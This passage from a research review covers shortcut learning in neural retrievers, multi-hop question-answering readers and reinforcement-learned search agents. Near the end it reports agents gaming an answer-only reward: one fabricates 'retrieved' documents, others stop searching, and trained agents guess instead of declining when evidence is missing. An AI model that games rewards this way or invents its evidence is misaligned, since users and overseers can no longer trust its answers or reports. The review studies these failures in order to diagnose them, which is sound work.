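| Same relation, different answer | Mukul Roy has citizenship in India. | Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria. |
| Relation against answer | Mukul Roy died in India. | Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria. |

In the first contrast, both sentences address the question, so a retriever that ignored the country would choose each about half the time. In the second, only the Bulgarian sentence is about citizenship, so a retriever that followed the question's relation would always choose it.

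To measure how strongly a model expects an answer, Avigad and colleagues had it complete the phrase "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" without any passage, and computed

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

They did this by connecting the trained retriever's representation to the word-prediction layer of its original language model. For each retriever, they then sampled 1,000 examples in which x was positive and correlated x with the difference between the two passages' retrieval scores. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

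| Retriever | Training | Same relation | Relation against answer | Chose the wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Questions with gold or answer-matched passages | 0.21 | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | Text without labels | 0.29 | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | Spider, then Natural Questions | 0.41 | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | Spider, then TriviaQA | 0.48 | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | Text without labels | 0.29 | 0.13 | 38.2% |
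| E5-large | Weakly supervised text pairs | 0.45 | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Includes questions written by a language model | 0.52 | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Includes questions written by a language model | 0.47 | 0.29 | 65.0% |

Every correlation is positive but moderate at most, ranging from 0.21 to 0.52 in the first contrast and from 0.13 to 0.30 in the second. Squaring the highest value in each range shows that the model's expectation accounts for at most about 27% of the variation in score differences in the first contrast and 9% in the second.

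The last column shows how often, on average, a retriever preferred a sentence like the one about where Roy died. The rate varies widely between relations. DPR chose the wrong relation for 100% of questions about manufacturers but only 0.9% of those about native languages. The substitute relations for manufacturers include ownership, which is close in meaning, so some of these choices may reflect similar wording more than knowledge of the answer.

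Avigad and colleagues note other limits. Their passages are single sentences made from templates, whereas real passages are longer and mention many names. The answers had to be single tokens (the units of text that a model predicts). They selected only examples in which the model already favoured the expected answer, so the percentages don't describe factual questions in general.

Preferring India over Bulgaria is harmless when India is correct, but the bias matters more when facts change or a question has several right answers. Avigad and colleagues tested the second case with QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many answers. In searches of ordinary passages, all the retrievers tended to rank evidence for an answer the model knew above evidence for the question's other correct answers. Well-known answers may also have clearer or more numerous passages, so the controlled pairs are better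 evidence of what causes the bias.

Answer matching makes the same mistake as a retriever with this bias. It would accept "Mukul Roy died in India" as good evidence of citizenship because the sentence contains "India". Training on such labels could therefore strengthen the bias, and the three versions of Spider provide some evidence on whether training on question-answer data does so. In the first contrast, the correlation was 0.29 for the original, 0.41 after tuning on Natural Questions and 0.48 after tuning on TriviaQA. With 1,000 examples each, chance is unlikely to explain either increase. The increases also don't seem to arise merely because tuning changed the predictions used to compute x, since the correlations were 0.24, 0.38 and 0.46 when Avigad and colleagues took the predictions from the original language model.

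This makes it plausible that tuning on question-answer data leads a retriever to rely more on expected answers, but it doesn't show that missing evidence labels are the reason. If the tuning followed Karpukhin and colleagues' procedure, Spider-NQ was trained on gold passages and Spider-Trivia on answer-matched ones, yet the correlation rose for both. The difference between 0.41 and 0.48 is small enough to be chance, and the two sets of questions differ anyway. The procedure's hard negatives could have contributed to both increases, because they always lack the answer string, even when the positives are gold passages.

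The comparison is also limited because each version of Spider had its own sample of examples, and no version was trained further on data unrelated to question answering. Tuning hardly changed how often Spider chose the wrong relation, which stayed between 39.8% and 42.5%. Since Spider and Contriever showed the bias without any labels, answer-only supervision can't be its original source.

### A preference for machine-written text

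Relevance labels can also teach a retriever to respond to a passage's style. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with language-model versions intended to have the same meaning. They scored the top five results for each question from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written).

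They compared three groups of retrievers:

| Training | Retrievers | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance labels | ANCE, TAS-B, coCondenser, RetroMAE, DRAGON | Machine-written text on all 14 datasets |
| General-purpose text matching, sometimes with retrieval data | BGE, BCE, GTE, E5, M3E | Mixed |
| No labels | Contriever, SimCSE, an unsupervised version of E5 | Mixed |

The groups differ in more than their labels, so Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO's own passages, Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012 and SimCSE's from 0.384 to −0.053. Across the three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 scores moved toward machine-written text. HotpotQA was an exception for Contriever, which strongly preferred machine-written passages before fine-tuning (−0.273) and had almost no preference afterwards (−0.004). Fine-tuning on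 the labels seems to move retrievers toward a mild preference for machine-written text, even when they start with a stronger one.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also investigates whether retrievers favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a language model can easily predict. Perplexity by itself explains very little, since its correlation with retrieval scores was only between −0.02 and −0.03. It was a possible explanation because Huang and colleagues found that passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, and that machine-written passages have lower perplexity than human ones. A retriever that learns to associate predictable text with relevance will therefore also favour machine-written text. Length doesn't explain this preference either, because it persisted when the machine-written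 passages were longer.

The choice of negatives mattered too. Huang and colleagues trained retrievers from the same language model on MS MARCO with three sets of negatives. When the negatives were only the positive passages of other questions, which should have a similar style to the positives, the average score was −0.023. It was −0.097 when they added a hard negative from the wider collection, and −0.109 when they used only hard negatives. Hard negatives are also more difficult to reject and may include relevant passages that nobody labelled, so style may not fully explain the difference. Leaving out hard negatives also made the retriever less accurate.

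## How do readers reach right answers without reasoning?

A reader can take shortcuts even when the retriever returns the right passages. Researchers first showed this with SQuAD, where each question comes with the paragraph that contains its answer.

### Sentences that share only the question's words

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, appended to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gives John Elway's age at that game, and one of the models they tested answered correctly, but it switched to "Jeff Dean" when they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

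They produced these distractors in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about ABC and domestic television becomes one about NBC and foreign television.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another person's name.
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
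4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the right answer.

The main test tried up to five distractor sentences on each question and kept the one that led to the model's worst answer. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the distractor sentence.

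Keeping the worst of several attempts exaggerates the effect, since people also make more mistakes over more attempts. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same procedure. With one distractor chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models still lost about 29 on average.

Word matching also seems to have helped the models answer correctly. Of the questions one model still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word phrase with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

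Adding distractors to the training data replaced one shortcut with another. Retraining raised a model's F1 on the distractor test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without retraining. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

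### Which cues a reader learns first

When several shortcuts work equally well, some are easier to learn than others. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three of them on SQuAD and Natural Questions:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Position | Take the answer from the first sentence |
| Word matching | Take the answer from the sentence that shares the longest phrase with the question |
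| Answer type | Take the only name in the passage of the type the question asks for |

Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained only on examples that all three rules could solve, then tested on examples that only one rule could solve. Both did best when position was the rule that worked, on both datasets and throughout training. They also did better when one of the other rules worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules.

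The researchers also estimated how many bits it takes to encode the correct answers with a model that learns from the examples as it goes. Fewer bits mean the task is easier to learn. For BERT on Natural Questions, the figure was 6.3 kilobits when only position worked, 11.8 when only answer type worked and 12.2 when only word matching worked. RoBERTa on SQuAD was an exception, with word matching slightly easier to learn than position.

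Multiple-choice questions allow a different shortcut, because some words are more common in correct options than in wrong ones. In RACE, a set of reading exam questions, the word most strongly associated with correct options was "and". Models at first tended to choose the option that shared the most words with the passage and question, but by the end of training they relied more on words associated with correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models can already detect overlapping words but need hundreds of training steps to learn a correlation specific to one dataset.

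Shortcuts that were easier to learn were also easier to counteract by changing the mix of training examples. BERT did equally well on SQuAD questions whether or not the answer was in the first sentence when 70% of its training answers were outside that sentence. For word matching and answer type, almost no mixture closed the gap between questions the shortcut could solve and questions it couldn't. Some of that gap may not be due to a shortcut, since a question that shares its wording with the evidence could be easier for any reader.

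### Multi-hop questions that one paragraph can answer

A multi-hop question should be harder to answer with such cues, because the reader has to connect two facts. For each question, HotpotQA's reading test provides two gold paragraphs and eight distractors that TF-IDF ranked as similar to the question. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) used this test to evaluate a version of BERT that processes each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, the model produces an answer and a score for the possibility that the paragraph contains no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph where that score is lowest.

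This reader can't use a fact from one paragraph to interpret another, but it scored 67.1 F1, while the best published systems scored just under 70. One question shows how this is possible. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. Answering it should require finding that the reserve protects bonobos and then finding their former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reader can pick that paragraph without identifying which animal the reserve protects.

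The answer type was often enough of a clue. When the researchers cut each question down to five words, starting from a question word such as "what" or "who", F1 fell only to 52.1.

People can use the same clues. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when the researchers withheld the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough:

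| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Requires both gold paragraphs | 27% |
| The distractors contain no plausible alternative | 35% |
| Part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| One sentence contains all the necessary information | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous annotation | 4% |

Better distractors could make questions in the second group require two paragraphs, but not those in the other groups. A typical question in the third group describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company has only one founder, so the reader can ignore the description no matter which other paragraphs it is given.

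Questions that required comparing facts from both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, were harder to answer this way. The reader's F1 on these questions was 54.5, close to chance.

The reader's score was also much lower, at 38.4, when it had to use ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, but much of that drop came from retrieval failures. With 500 retrieved paragraphs it scored 39.1, and adding the two gold paragraphs raised this to 53.1. So it could answer many questions from a single paragraph, even among hundreds of others.

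Min and colleagues also chose distractors to mislead this particular reader, taking the eight of 50 similar paragraphs that it rated most likely to contain the answer. F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on distractors chosen the same way raised it to 60.1.

### Finding the answer sentence without the passage's help

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted the reader even further, to one sentence at a time. The reader only had to choose a sentence containing the answer, which it learned to do by answer matching.

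The model chose a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence that names the answer, Delhi, also contains the words "hotel company", "head office" and "Oberoi", so the reader can find it without learning how the family and the company are connected. The share of questions a reader could answer this way is somewhat lower than 57.2%, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers.

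On WikiHop, a multi-hop dataset with multiple-choice answers, the model was right 59.7% of the time when given only the question and the options, without the passages. The best of three published systems that read the passages reached 64.8%. Often only one option was of the right type, such as the only organisation listed for a question about someone's employer.

Chen and Durrett made a ten-option version of HotpotQA by adding nine random names from the documents to each correct answer. A model without the passages got 68.0% right, and the best model trained on this version with the passages got 70.0%. Random names are easy to rule out, so this result is less informative about the original task, where the reader has to find the answer in the text. But it shows that a model can do nearly as well on multiple-choice questions without reading the passages.

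### Documents that give the shortcut a wrong answer

These restricted models show that shortcuts exist in the data, but an ordinary reader given the full input might not use them. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions, then tested whether readers rely on them by adding documents in which the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

In one example, the reader has to find the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier used to be a software engineer. One gold document says he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives the company's headquarters as Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so the reader can find the answer from that word alone.

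In a copy of the second document, the researchers changed Mumbai to Delhi and replaced the company's name with "Valencia Street Circuit", an unrelated title from the dataset. Mumbai is still the only correct answer because Warrier didn't work for the company in the copy. A reader that only looks for a headquarters now has two candidates, Mumbai and Delhi.

They also added another document with the same borrowed title, so that a reader couldn't spot the fake as the only one whose title appears nowhere else. In a check of 50 examples, none of the fake documents contradicted the right answer.

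The table gives exact match scores before and after adding up to four fake documents for each gold document that contained the answer. The one-hop reader was a standard model at the time, and the two-hop reader has a component that focuses on different parts of the question at each step.

| Reader | Labels besides the answer | Original documents | With fake documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | None | 42.3 | 26.7 |
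| One-hop | Supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| Two-hop | Name linking the documents | 47.7 | 34.7 |
| Two-hop | Linking name and supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 |

The first two rows are the most useful for judging answer-only supervision. On the original documents, the reader trained on answers alone did almost as well as the one that also had evidence labels. With the fake documents, the answer-only reader lost 15.7 points and the labelled reader lost 9.1. Scores on the original documents therefore did not reveal how much more the answer-only reader relied on shortcuts. In 96.3% of the labelled one-hop reader's new errors, its answer included text from a fake document.

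However, evidence labels did not fully solve the problem. Adding sentence labels to the two-hop reader slightly lowered its score on both sets of documents.

### The DiRe probe

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, developed a way to estimate how much of any reader's score it could get through disconnected reasoning, or DiRe. Their probe removes evidence instead of adding fake documents. For a question with two supporting facts, it works as follows:

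1. Remove the first supporting fact and run the reader on everything else.
2. Restore that fact, remove the second one and run the reader again.
3. Keep the answer that the reader gave with more confidence.
4. If that answer is right, count it as a success for disconnected reasoning.

The reader never has both facts in the same run, so it can't have used one to select the other. The probe keeps whichever of the reader's two answers has the higher confidence score and compares it with the correct answer.

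One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. The two supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A reader should use the year from the first fact to find the second. But India is the only country in the supplied text with a date of independence, so the reader can pick it without knowing when the Cold War started.

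Suppose that, without the Cold War fact, the reader answers "India" with a confidence of 0.8. Without the fact about India, it guesses another country with a confidence of 0.2. The probe keeps "India", which is correct, and counts the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning. If the text had given independence dates for several countries, the reader would have had no good way to choose among them without the Cold War fact.

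With more than two supporting facts, the probe divides them into two groups in every possible way (three ways for three facts, seven for four) and removes each group in turn. Success on any division counts, because skipping one connection is enough to avoid the intended reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues estimated how much of a model's ordinary score could come from disconnected reasoning, that is, from answering without ever having both facts together. For each question, they took the lower of the model's normal F1 and its F1 on the probe. XLNet, a language model about the same size as BERT, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. It could earn 54.4 of those points through disconnected reasoning, so they attribute only the other 17.5 to connecting facts. An older recurrent network scored about 60 overall but earned roughly as many points as XLNet by connecting facts, so most of XLNet's improvement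 came from better disconnected reasoning.

Removing a paragraph also gives the reader input unlike its training data. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the probe after briefly training on 1% and 5% of the incomplete examples, and the estimates hardly changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect facts. As expected, its score on the probe nearly matched its ordinary score.

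The probe tests evidence selection in the same way. The reader selects supporting facts in each run, and the probe combines the two selections. After training on the incomplete examples, XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs this way with an F1 of 91.2. A reader can therefore give the right answer and list all the right evidence without using one fact to find the other.

### What the probe misses

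The 17.5 points are an estimate of what the model could not get without both facts, and they don't directly measure its reasoning. A reader might connect the facts when it has both and guess when one is missing, as the graduate students presumably did. The probe would count that guess as disconnected reasoning, even though the reader had reasoned properly on the full text. The remaining 54.4 points are therefore better understood as the most that disconnected reasoning could explain.

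The probe also penalizes a reader that supplies the missing fact from memory. A model that remembers when the Cold War started can connect that year to India's independence without the first passage.

However, the probe doesn't detect bad reasoning when a reader needs both facts but combines them in a way that makes no sense.

Finally, the probe can remove gold evidence only if someone has labeled it, which rules out datasets that contain only questions and answers. Incomplete labels are also a problem, because an unlabeled passage that supports the answer stays in the text. This seems to be rare in HotpotQA's sets of ten paragraphs, where crowd workers found that only 2 of 115 other paragraphs could replace a gold one. Incomplete labels would matter more in a search of all of Wikipedia.

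### Requiring the reader to notice missing evidence

Trivedi and colleagues also used incomplete contexts to make a harder test, which they call contrastive support sufficiency. Each question comes in three versions, one with both supporting facts and two that each lack one of them. They remove an irrelevant paragraph from the complete version so that its length doesn't reveal that it is complete. The reader must classify each version as having enough information or not, and it gets credit for its answer only if it is right about all three.

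The Cold War question shows why this test is harder to pass with a shortcut. When the Cold War fact is missing, a disconnected reader may substitute a sentence about a war that started in 1950. It then appears to have enough information, with one fact about a war and another about a country. A reader that compares the years will detect that 1950 doesn't match India's independence in 1947.

To measure how well disconnected reasoning could do on each test, the researchers trained XLNet on the corresponding probes. Its answer F1 was 59.8 on the original HotpotQA and 40.7 on the new version. Disconnected reasoning still works on some questions in the new version because a reader can sometimes check for each fact separately. For example, if it can recognize the sentence about the Cold War in isolation, it doesn't have to compare that sentence with anything else.

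The sufficiency test also reduced disconnected reasoning more than Jiang and Bansal's fake documents did. On a joint score for answers and supporting sentences, XLNet could reach 47 through disconnected reasoning with the fake documents, 36 with the sufficiency test, and 33 with both.

### How MuSiQue resists shortcuts

To build MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined pairs in which the answer to the first question appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

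Two filters removed pairs that a reader could answer without making the connection:

- They discarded the first question if trained models could usually answer it without any passage. About 75% of the first questions remained.
- They masked the name that links the two questions, so that the second becomes "Who succeeded [blank]?", and gave it to models along with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, they generally discarded the question. Only 26.5% of the second questions remained.

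They then linked the remaining pairs into longer chains, and crowd workers wrote each chain as one natural-language question. To find distractors, they searched with the component questions after removing the linking names, so the results match the question's wording but not the name the reader has to work out. They searched only paragraphs that are gold evidence for other questions, so a reader can't identify the evidence by its style or subject.

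The training and test questions also share no single-hop component question, component answer or supporting paragraph. Without this separation, a model could memorize one hop in training and reuse it in the test.

To see whether these steps mattered, they left out two of them and measured the F1 of three readers:

| Version of the dataset | One paragraph | Paragraphs without the question | Question and all paragraphs |
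|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the two filters | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random split into training and test sets | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

The random split had the largest effect. A model that wasn't given the question got an F1 of 69.5, which suggests that it mostly recognised paragraphs and answers from training. Without the filters, a reader given one paragraph did almost as well as one given all of them.

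The next table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, reported that a single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower there than on HotpotQA, and took this as evidence that many of its questions need multi-hop reasoning. The later comparison found a smaller difference between those two datasets and a much larger one for MuSiQue:

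| F1 for answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Reader with one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Reader with only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Reader trained on the DiRe probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

A low score on the probe can also mean that the questions are hard in general. On MuSiQue, the same type of reader scored 47.3 with all the evidence at once, so disconnected reasoning could still reach about 80% of that score, the same proportion as on 2WikiMultihopQA. MuSiQue's clearer advantage is that shortcuts fall 40 points short of human performance, compared with 16 on HotpotQA.

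The filters aren't perfect either. When the researchers reapplied them with models trained on the finished dataset, about a fifth of the later-hop questions in the validation set failed.

A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the question's steps. As in the sufficiency test, a reader earns credit only if it judges both the original and the copy correctly. The reader given one paragraph scored 2.3 on this version, and the best reader given all the paragraphs scored 34.8.

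### Shortcuts despite evidence labels

Many of the readers in these experiments were trained on more than answers. XLNet, for instance, also learned from HotpotQA's labels for supporting paragraphs and sentences, yet disconnected reasoning could still achieve most of its score. So answer-only supervision can't be the only cause of these shortcuts. If a dataset lets a reader find each fact separately, labels that identify both facts don't force it to connect them.

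Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023) make a more direct comparison in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*. They trained one group of readers to produce only the answer, and another to produce the titles of the supporting passages and other evidence before the answer. Both groups used the language model T5 in two sizes. A lower DiRe score means less disconnected reasoning.

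| Model size and training target | HotpotQA F1 | HotpotQA DiRe score | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, answer only | 75.2 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Base, evidence and answer | 75.7 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Large, answer only | 79.4 | 53.5 | 46.7 |
| Large, evidence and answer | 79.0 | 48.8 | 53.9 |

Evidence labels lowered the DiRe score by about five points but hardly affected the ordinary score on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, they raised the ordinary score by five to seven points. This fits the idea that learning the intended steps helps more when shortcuts are less reliable, although the two datasets also use different kinds of evidence labels. The larger models had slightly higher DiRe scores, so greater size didn't reduce disconnected reasoning in this comparison.

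Training a reader to list its evidence also doesn't guarantee that the list is right. On a HotpotQA question about which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964, a reader trained on evidence labels correctly answered "Dewey Lake Monster", but the evidence path it listed began with Chessie, a sea monster, instead of Bigfoot.

### Evidence from current language models

Recent language models are far more capable than these readers, and the evidence on whether they still take the same shortcuts is mostly indirect. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested five recent models on MuSiQue and a second multi-hop dataset, varying the position of the evidence among 18 documents. Accuracy fell to the level set by the piece of evidence in the worst position. This is some evidence against the simplest shortcut, because a model that used only the last document in the reasoning chain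 wouldn't be affected by the position of the first.

Models that reason at length before answering did as well with all the distractors as with only the gold documents, so they could apparently find the evidence in a long text. But this doesn't show that they connected the facts, since a model could use the same shortcut, or its memory, in both conditions.

Other work finds that shortcuts persist, at least when models recall facts from memory. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed cases where the model could jump directly from question to answer. The result concerns associations stored in the model, so it may not apply to questions that come with passages.

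Newer evaluations also check the intermediate steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) sorts the errors in six models' written reasoning on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue into seven categories. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-hop questions with an answer for every step, which took more than 300 hours to annotate. These answers can reveal when a model gets the final answer right despite an earlier mistake. But a model could get every step right without using one answer to find the next, and the DiRe probe tests for this. None of these four studies reports that probe's results for a current language model.

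## What do search agents learn from a reward for the final answer?

A search agent writes its own queries and decides when it has read enough to answer, so it has to learn both how to find evidence and how to use it from a reward for the final answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), all from March 2025, showed that this can work. All three use reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts many questions and training makes the text of its more successful attempts more likely.

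### How the agents train

An attempt at a question runs as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about what it needs to find.
2. It writes a search query between special markers, and the program pauses it there.
3. A retriever, which stays fixed during training, returns the best few passages, and the program pastes them into the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text, either with another search or with a final answer.
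5. The program compares the answer with the reference and gives the whole attempt one reward.

Nobody labels the queries or the passages, so this is answer-only supervision again.

The text of each attempt mixes the model's own words with passages from the retriever. Training masks the passages, meaning it leaves them out of the loss, because otherwise a successful attempt would also teach the model to reproduce them. In Search-R1, average exact match across seven benchmarks was 43.1 with masking and 34.3 without it.

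Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else. ReSearch gives the answer's F1 score, or 0.1 if the answer shares no words with the reference but the attempt follows the required format. R1-Searcher starts with 350 questions on which the agent earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for the right format, regardless of its answer. It then switches to F1, with a penalty of 2 for a broken format.

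### One reward for a whole attempt

ReSearch trains with a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the model's text in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the question about the state where Sang-Wook Cheong works, and an exact match earns 1. Two attempts succeed, so the mean is 0.4 and the sample standard deviation is 0.55:

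| Pages the agent found | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheong and Rutgers | New Jersey | 1 | +1.10 |
| Neither | New Jersey (a guess) | 1 | +1.10 |
| Cheong and Rutgers | Rutgers, New Jersey | 0 | −0.73 |
| Cheong only | New York | 0 | −0.73 |
| Neither | California | 0 | −0.73 |

The guess gets the same reward as the answer based on both pages. If the guess had been the only success, its advantage would have been +1.79. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the outcome doesn't reflect why an answer was right.

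The third attempt shows the opposite error. Its searches were as good as those in the first, but the advantage applies to every word the model wrote, so training discourages those queries because of how the agent worded its answer. As with spurious passages, some of these errors will cancel out over many questions, but errors from guesses that succeed for a consistent reason, such as a fact in parametric memory, won't.

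If all five attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group about how to answer. The retriever in the Alabama example likewise learned nothing when the reader did equally well with every passage. Such ties are common. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 768 groups of five attempts from short training runs and found tied answer scores in 332. In 183 of those, every attempt scored zero.

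The best Search-R1 agent used an older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from the text so far, so different parts of an attempt can have different advantages. But the second network also learns only from final rewards, so it has no independent information about which passages support the answer.

### The gains in accuracy

Despite this crude signal, the agents improved a great deal. The table gives exact match for Search-R1 and three alternatives built on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

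| Method | Seven benchmarks | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no further training | 18.1 | 18.3 | 3.1 |
| One search using the question, no further training | 30.4 | 29.9 | 5.8 |
| Answer reward, no search | 27.6 | 24.2 | 8.3 |
| Answer reward and search (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 43.3 | 19.6 |

The agent also learned to search more often as training went on. It trained only on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the improvement on the other five benchmarks can't come from memorizing their questions.

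ReSearch trained only on MuSiQue, whose questions are harder to answer through shortcuts, and improved on three other multi-hop datasets too. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its 7-billion-parameter agent reached an exact match score of 47.6, compared with 27.9 for the best method that used prompting alone.

The answer reward also did better than training on worked examples. Song and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate 4,768 successful attempts and another through reinforcement learning. On average across three datasets, the correct answer appeared in 50.1% of the first model's answers and 60.6% of the second's. When asked when the last king of Britain's House of Hanover died, the first model wrongly recalled that the king was George III and searched for the date of his death. The second model searched for the king's identity first, found William IV, and then looked up the right date.

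But the method can fail to teach multi-step search. When Search-R1 started from a 3-billion-parameter base model, it scored 4.9 on MuSiQue, about the same as the 4.7 from a single search without training. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 15.0 by adding a reward for the correct format. A model that doesn't write its queries in the right format can't search, so training can't reward it for searching.

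### Right answers without evidence

An agent can raise its reward without finding evidence if it already remembers the answer. Jin and colleagues tested an extreme case by training an agent with a search engine that returned random passages. The agent quickly learned to stop searching, but still got 24.1% of the answers exactly right across the seven benchmarks and 49.4% on TriviaQA. An agent with a good retriever got 43.0% across the benchmarks and 63.8% on TriviaQA. The agent that found no useful evidence in training therefore scored more than half as high, although the agent with a good retriever may not have used memory to answer all the questions that the other agent got right.

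Song and colleagues observed similar behaviour with a working search engine. Without the first training stage, which rewards searching, an agent built on the language model Llama answered without retrieving anything. Another agent wrote its own "retrieved" documents without issuing a query, so the researchers added a format rule against it.

The reward can also teach an agent to guess when the evidence doesn't exist. Under exact match, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured this with questions whose evidence had been deleted from the corpus. Before Search-R1 training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of them. After at most 100 training steps, it declined 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

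*Clearing the FoG* (2026) found that agents missed evidence when searching a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact links two things through a relation. An agent trained on outcomes failed to retrieve 46% of the facts that supported the answers. A different agent, which relied on prompting, answered 39.3% of the questions correctly but found the correct answer in the graph for only 35.7%, so at least 9% of its correct answers must have come from somewhere else.

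How often this happens depends on the questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on questions that require long searches. For 366 questions, some agents retrieved gold evidence and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. On questions like these, a correct answer is good evidence that the agent found the right text, so rewarding the answer also indirectly rewards finding that text. The agent's memory may still have helped it choose its queries.

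### Exact match or partial credit?

F1 produces fewer ties than exact match. In the Cheong example, the five attempts would earn 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 under F1. "Rutgers, New Jersey" would have an advantage of +0.33 instead of −0.73, so training would no longer discourage the searches that led to it. The guess would still earn the same reward as the fully supported answer.

Partial credit can also reward a wrong answer. If four attempts answered "California" and one answered "New York", exact match would give them all 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. F1 would give "New York" 0.5 for sharing the word "New" with the correct answer, and that attempt would get an advantage of +1.79.

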